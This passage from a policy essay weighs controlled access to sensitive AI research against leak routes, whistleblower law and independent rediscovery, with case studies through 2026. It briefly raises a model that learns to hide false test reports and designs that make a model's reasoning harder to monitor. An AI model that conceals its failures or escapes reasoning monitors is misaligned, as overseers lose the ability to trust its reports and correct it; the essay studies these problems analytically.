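Structured access could still help with some research findings. In the earlier example of the false test reports, the university researcher wants to know whether the repaired model has only learned to hide them. The company could let her question the model remotely, or apply the secret training method to a small model that she supplies and let her test the result. Shevlane suggests a similar arrangement for studying a model's inner workings, in which the researcher sends in an analysis program and the developer runs it and returns the results. With such access, the university researcher might well catch the model hiding its failures. But she would have to trust that the company used the method it described, and she couldn't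 read the method to look for a flaw that her tests had missed.

One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy doesn't share out that power either, because each user can use the system freely but has no say over what others do with it. He would have governments or independent bodies set the rules, and he suggests a shared platform where experts decide who may use models from many developers. This is a good answer to people who want every model released, but it doesn't help an applicant whom a developer turns away before any such body exists.

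### Promises to share data

Many scientists offer access on request without any committee or platform, by writing in their papers that readers can ask them for the data. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) tested how often this works in biomedicine. The study covered all 3,556 articles published in January 2019 by 333 open-access journals from the publisher BioMed Central. Of these, 3,416 had a statement about their data, and the most common kind (42%) offered the data on reasonable request.

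The researchers then requested the data behind the 1,792 papers whose statements indicated a willingness to share. Only 254 (14%) of those asked replied, and 122 (6.8%) provided the data. Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who promise to share are no more likely to do so than authors who make no promise.

Smaller studies had similar results. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports that of 38 researchers who were emailed after indicating that their data were available, 16 replied and six sent data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* found five trials that promised data on request, but its team followed the stated procedure for each and reached no one. In *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten researchers for data that their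 journals required them to share. Four refused, even after being reminded of the rule, three never responded, and two email addresses no longer worked.

These figures may be too pessimistic for AI. Medical researchers often hold patients' records, which gives them a reason to refuse that a machine-learning team withholding code may not have. The requests also came from people studying data sharing, and an author might make more effort for someone who wanted to build on her work. But in the largest study, far more requests were ignored than refused, and AI researchers change jobs and ignore emails too. A team that withholds a dangerous method and adds "available on request" should expect most requests to fail unless it gives someone the job of answering them.

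### The genetic database

NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds genetic and health data from research participants, many of whom agreed only to certain kinds of study. A committee decides who may use each dataset.

Applicants must be permanent employees of their institution, at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Students and postdoctoral fellows can work with the data only under someone who qualifies, so under similar rules the master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 could not have applied for access to it. An official at the applicant's institution checks and signs the request before the committee sees it. The committee compares the proposed research with the limits on how the data can be used, and can approve the request, reject it or send it back for changes. NIH lists common reasons for rejection, including inadequate approval from an ethics board, a purpose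 those limits do not allow, and mistakes about who holds which role.

Access lasts a year. The researcher must then report on her work and either renew the project or close it. Her institution shares responsibility for keeping the data safe, so NIH can still hold the institution accountable if she leaves.

NIH does not say in its instructions how long a decision takes. *Access Data*, the guide to FITBIR, an NIH database on brain injuries, gives about ten business days for the committee to approve a request. If dbGaP is similar, the wait is short compared with most research projects, though getting the institution's signature or correcting a form would add to it. An AI researcher who wants to check a new attack before criminals find it might need an answer much sooner.

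NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 cases of rule-breaking between 2007 and July 2018. In one, an institution had submitted data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users had already downloaded the dataset. NIH asked them to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses, and confirmed that they had. Thirty-eight cases in eleven years is not many, but the list can include only violations that NIH found out about, and a researcher who quietly gave a copy to a friend would probably not be on it.

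NIH has tightened its rules since then. COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024), written for research universities, says that software developers who work with the controlled data must report a violation within 24 hours of learning about it. ImmPort, which holds data on the immune system, requires proof of identity, a review by federal employees and a signed agreement before it releases controlled data. From December 2025 to March 2026, NIH took public comments on a new draft policy for controlled access and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

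The database shows that committees can run access on request for many years. It is weaker evidence that committees can keep out a determined enemy, because they mainly check whether a project respects what participants agreed to. Deletion also works better for genetic data than for an AI method, because people can remember a method after deleting the files but can't remember thousands of genomes.

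### Schemes of 2025 and 2026

The closest test of access on request for dangerous AI research comes from biology. Microsoft researchers and their partners found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins, such as ricin, so that the software that screens DNA orders no longer recognised them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked in secret for ten months with DNA suppliers and others to develop better screening. They delayed their paper until the fixes were in wide use, and *Science* published it in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code.

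The team had consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything released so that the work could be repeated, while others wanted restraint. As a compromise, a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls the withheld material. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by danger, and successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement suited to the material they will receive.

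Microsoft also planned for the problems that make ordinary promises to share fail. It gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Someone who applies in ten years should therefore still find someone to answer, whereas Savage and Vickers wrote to email addresses that no longer worked. IBBIS can also release material once the danger has passed.

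It is unclear how well the scheme works. No figures have turned up for how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long applicants waited. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the committee screens applicants carefully, approves everyone or has received hardly any requests.

IBBIS also has a possible conflict of interest. In July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues) reported tests of the improved software on short pieces of redesigned genes. Two of the four programs reliably detected pieces only 50 DNA letters long, and updated versions of the other two did better than before. The supplementary data are available only through IBBIS, which employs one of the paper's authors, so a sceptic who wants to check the result must apply to an organisation with a stake in it. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated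 anyone unfairly, and its committee may be independent, but a body with no connection to the authors would be safer.

Others propose tiers for a wider range of biological material. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each kind could help an AI model learn something dangerous. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommend tiered access to the tools, which would also let developers oversee how people use them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, would keep one category of information out of models' training and give another to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them.

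*BioTIER* also points out that nobody has systematically introduced such verification for AI and biology, though individual companies have started. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their planned work, and offers those that pass vetting access to its main models for legitimate biology. This is structured access to a model, so it does not give critics OpenAI's unpublished findings.

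Microsoft hopes its scheme will be a template for other fields, but vetting applicants would be harder in AI. A biosecurity committee can ask whether an applicant has a real laboratory and a good reason to study toxins. The rival company in the example of the false test reports would easily pass a check like that, so a committee for AI research would also have to ask what else an applicant could do with the material.

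## How private AI research leaks

Private research can leak even when a committee approves the right applicants, because one of them may pass it on or someone may steal it from the committee. AI companies have lost private material by at least six routes, and several of those losses had little to do with whom the company trusted.

### Recipients and colleagues who pass material on

The leak of Meta's LLaMA language model is the best-known case of a recipient breaking the terms. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups, who had to apply and agree to use it only for research. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model had already spread widely, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on ordinary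 laptops. Two US senators complained to Meta in June, and in July Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to download.

Meta said that month that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model, but did not say how many it had approved. A large group of recipients was unlikely to keep the model private. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 99.9% chance of keeping to the terms, the chance that all of them will is about 37%. The leaker needed no special skill, because the model was a set of files that anyone could copy.

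In early April 2023, a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that Google had "no moat", or lasting advantage over free models, partly because outsiders had improved Meta's leaked model so quickly. Bloomberg reported that Google staff shared the memo thousands of times. Someone then posted it on a public chat server, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May.

The memo contained opinions and no training method, so the leak did little more than embarrass Google. But thousands of people had read the memo and Google had no list of them, so it would have had trouble even narrowing down the suspects. Conjecture's rules address this by requiring each secret project to have a document that names everyone who knows about it.

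### Intruders and open storage

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the company's few hundred employees and its board about the break-in in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

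Someone stole details of OpenAI's designs, but the public did not learn of the theft for more than a year. It is unclear whether anyone used the stolen details.

Spies can also listen to conversations. In 2026, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. If the allegation is true, sharing secrets aloud instead of in writing, as Conjecture advises, protects them less than it seems to.

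Anthropic leaked private information in March 2026 without a break-in. It had left close to 3,000 unpublished files from its website publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model in which it warned about the model's hacking ability. Fortune reported the contents after outside security researchers examined the files. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing software, removed public access and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. It announced Mythos the following month.

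The exposure revealed that the model existed, roughly how capable it was and what Anthropic planned to do with it, but not how to build it. This information was still useful to rivals and attackers. Anthropic had wanted to give defenders a head start, but choosing early customers carefully could not keep the plan secret once the company had left it on an open website.

### Employees who leave

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and had legitimate access to documents about the chips and software it uses to train AI. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of these documents to a personal account. During that time, he was also dealing with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023, about a year and a half after he began. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage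 and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding's case is well documented because he took files, which left records that an engineer who takes only what she remembers would not leave. California courts refuse to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor, so an engineer can learn at one company which experiments failed and start work at a rival the next month. She is not allowed to share trade secrets, but she can hardly ignore what she knows about which ideas are not worth trying.

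### Employees who share out of concern

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had worked on a team that looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that OpenAI had fired both him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly revealed.

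Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. He had written a document about the preparation, safety and security that very capable AI would need, and shared it with outsiders for comment. He said he had first checked it for sensitive information, and that colleagues often asked for comments this way. The disputed part was OpenAI's planning horizon, which he thought its chief executive mentioned in public all the time. Only three outside researchers received the document, and according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* this was six months before he was fired.

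After a serious security incident, he had also written some board members a memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the document did no visible harm in those six months, and the board was the proper place for the memo. By OpenAI's account, he gave outsiders something he had no authority to share. Both accounts may be honest, since the two sides disagree mostly about whether an employee may decide for himself which outsiders are safe to consult.

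### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

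OpenAI's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, employees of several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen colleagues, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

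METR had also hired Greenblatt to analyse records of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, worried that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt messaged each other on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

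On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the source. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

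| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which message was wrong | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
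| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for her access to end nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI says it fired three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a 9 October statement in which research leaders said the investigation had found more than the researchers had described, but did not say what.

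Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific accusation in writing. Later in October, the three researchers said they had still received no written explanation.

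Korbak could have broken OpenAI's rules by using an unapproved app and still be right that he didn't leak a secret. The timing suggests that OpenAI connected the researchers with the article about Astra, but it doesn't show that they were the source. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt, who denies giving The Information anything confidential. The messages might have settled part of the dispute if they still existed. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do leave less for a thief to steal, but they also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person.

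In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of how OpenAI had treated earlier critics. That treatment is a reason for suspicion, but those outsiders had not seen the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish it.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. They warned that the firings were frightening former colleagues, and Korbak later said that some no longer dared to talk to outside groups or raise concerns.

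The evidence for this chilling effect comes from the people OpenAI fired, who know the staff well but are not neutral. But the effect they describe doesn't depend on who is right about the leak. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so her safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. Under Anthropic's rule, which is easier to follow, staff should share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures.

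OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only actions that required some sacrifice could reassure its employees. OpenAI has since taken some action. Balesni and Korbak had feared that it would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with four groups, including METR. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Mowshowitz later reported, in a post on the four agreements, that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. METR has meanwhile hired Greenblatt.

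### When the law protects a disclosure

A leak and a protected disclosure both break the holder's terms, but the law forbids the employer to punish an employee for a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on what the employee reports, whom she tells and what she reasonably believes, so good intentions alone are not enough.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law that covers private AI employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only people who report violations of the law. New York is an exception. Many dangers of advanced AI are not illegal, so an employee who discovers one may have no violation to report. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose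 a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

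California's SB 53 now fills part of the gap. Its text, as given by Counsel Stack, bars AI developers from preventing or punishing certain disclosures by employees to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear exactly who qualifies.

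That second kind of report must concern a danger on the scale of the catastrophes in SB 53's incident rules. But a foreseeable and material risk of such harm is enough under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, even if they turn out to be wrong. Employers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

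SB 53 does not list independent evaluators or journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. If an OpenAI employee learned that a model had hidden a dangerous ability, the law could protect her for telling the attorney general, but not for telling METR. It might also protect Korbak for his internal warnings about monitoring, if he was a covered employee and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. He would still have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

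The evaluators have even less protection. Legislators removed contractors from this part of SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and an assessor METR sends into OpenAI is not an OpenAI employee.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not it involves a violation of law or a catastrophe. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but that it was still pending on 5 November. He has also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The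 Senate's July vote on whether to begin debating that bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk, and debate had still not begun by early November.

The European Union has broader rules. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and former staff, and has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A person may report within the company or go straight to an authority. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or without reporting first if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. If she meets the directive's conditions, she may lawfully reveal a trade secret in her report, and an employer who then punishes her has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive only protects reports about breaches of EU law, so an engineer who objects to a dangerous but lawful design has to rely on her own country's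 rules. Some countries go further, such as France, where the law also protects people who report a threat to the general interest.

### Secrets lost without a leak

Other people can sometimes work out a secret from what its holder leaves out. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that those countries were secretly trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The scientists who agreed to stop publishing protected their results but revealed how important the results were.

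Readers can work out a blacked-out word from the width of the gap and the surrounding sentence. In 2004, the researchers David Naccache and Claire Whelan tried this on a word that officials had removed from a published US intelligence briefing. They identified the typeface, used a computer to list the words that would fit the gap exactly, and kept those that made sense in the sentence. The most plausible was "Egyptian".

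Readers of an AI report can use elimination in a similar way. If a rival can think of eight explanations for a company's sudden progress and the published part of an assessment rules out five, the rival has only three left to try. METR's report on Anthropic ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speedup, which is useful to the public but also saves rivals some searching. A company can make its redactions less informative by removing whole sections instead of single words and replacing them with gaps of a standard length, but it can't easily hide that something worked.

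Rivals may also make the same discovery independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The agency kept this work secret until 1997, even though American researchers had published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977.

AI methods may not stay secret as long. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model and kept the training method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method in January 2025. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so the rediscovery may not have been entirely independent. OpenAI had used the ideas for some time before the release,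 but its advantage lasted about four months once rivals could see that the ideas worked.

Rediscovery limits how much a group can gain by restricting its membership. Suppose each of *n* insiders has a chance *a* of revealing a secret in a year, and each of *k* rival teams has a chance *b* of discovering it. If these events are independent, the chance that the secret survives the year is (1 − *a*)ⁿ(1 − *b*)ᵏ. With 20 insiders at 1% each and five rivals at 20% each, that is about 27%. Halving the number of insiders raises it only to 30%. If each rival has just a 1% chance, the same change raises it from 78% to 86%. Restricting membership therefore helps most with findings that nobody else is close to making.

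Nobody has good figures for how often outsiders independently rediscover private AI research. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 software flaws and estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of such flaws within a year. The rate may be higher for AI research, because many teams work on the same problems with similar tools, whereas a software flaw is hard to find by chance.

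### Which losses a stricter choice would have prevented

| Case | Time until exposure | Would stricter choice of recipients have helped? | What else might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | About a week | Yes, with a much smaller group | Letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers |
| Google memo | About a month | Yes, if the author had limited its readers | A list of readers |
| OpenAI's forum | Unknown | Only a little | Keeping designs off a forum open to all staff |
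| Anthropic's drafts | Unknown | No | Checking storage settings |
| Ding | About 19 months before Google found out | Probably not, since his job required access | Earlier checks on large transfers |
| Aschenbrenner's document | No public exposure at the time | It depends on who had the right to choose | A clear rule on outside feedback |

Choosing members more strictly would clearly have helped in two of the six cases, and in both the group was very large. This suggests that a holder who already shares with only a few people should next improve where those people keep the files, rather than interview new members for longer. Searching for a leaker can also do harm. During its search, OpenAI lost three people who worked on model safety, and the public still doesn't know whether it found the leak.

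Known leaks are a biased sample, as Grimes's scandals were, so nobody can calculate from these cases what share of secrets leak. No leak of MIRI's undisclosed research has become widely known, which might mean that its small group kept the research secure or that no outsider wanted it enough to try to get it. Large companies also attract more thieves and reporters than a research group of a dozen people, so their leaks are a poor guide to how likely a small group's research is to leak.

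The sample is also biased towards leaks that somebody noticed. Files on a message board and memos in the press are easy to notice. But a researcher who tells a friend at a rival company which method worked leaves no trace, and if the rival's next model is better, people will assume its own engineers found the improvement. Companies probably hide other losses too, since OpenAI kept a known break-in from the public for more than a year. Tips between friends may be the most common kind of leak, and choosing recipients carefully would do more to prevent them than any other kind.
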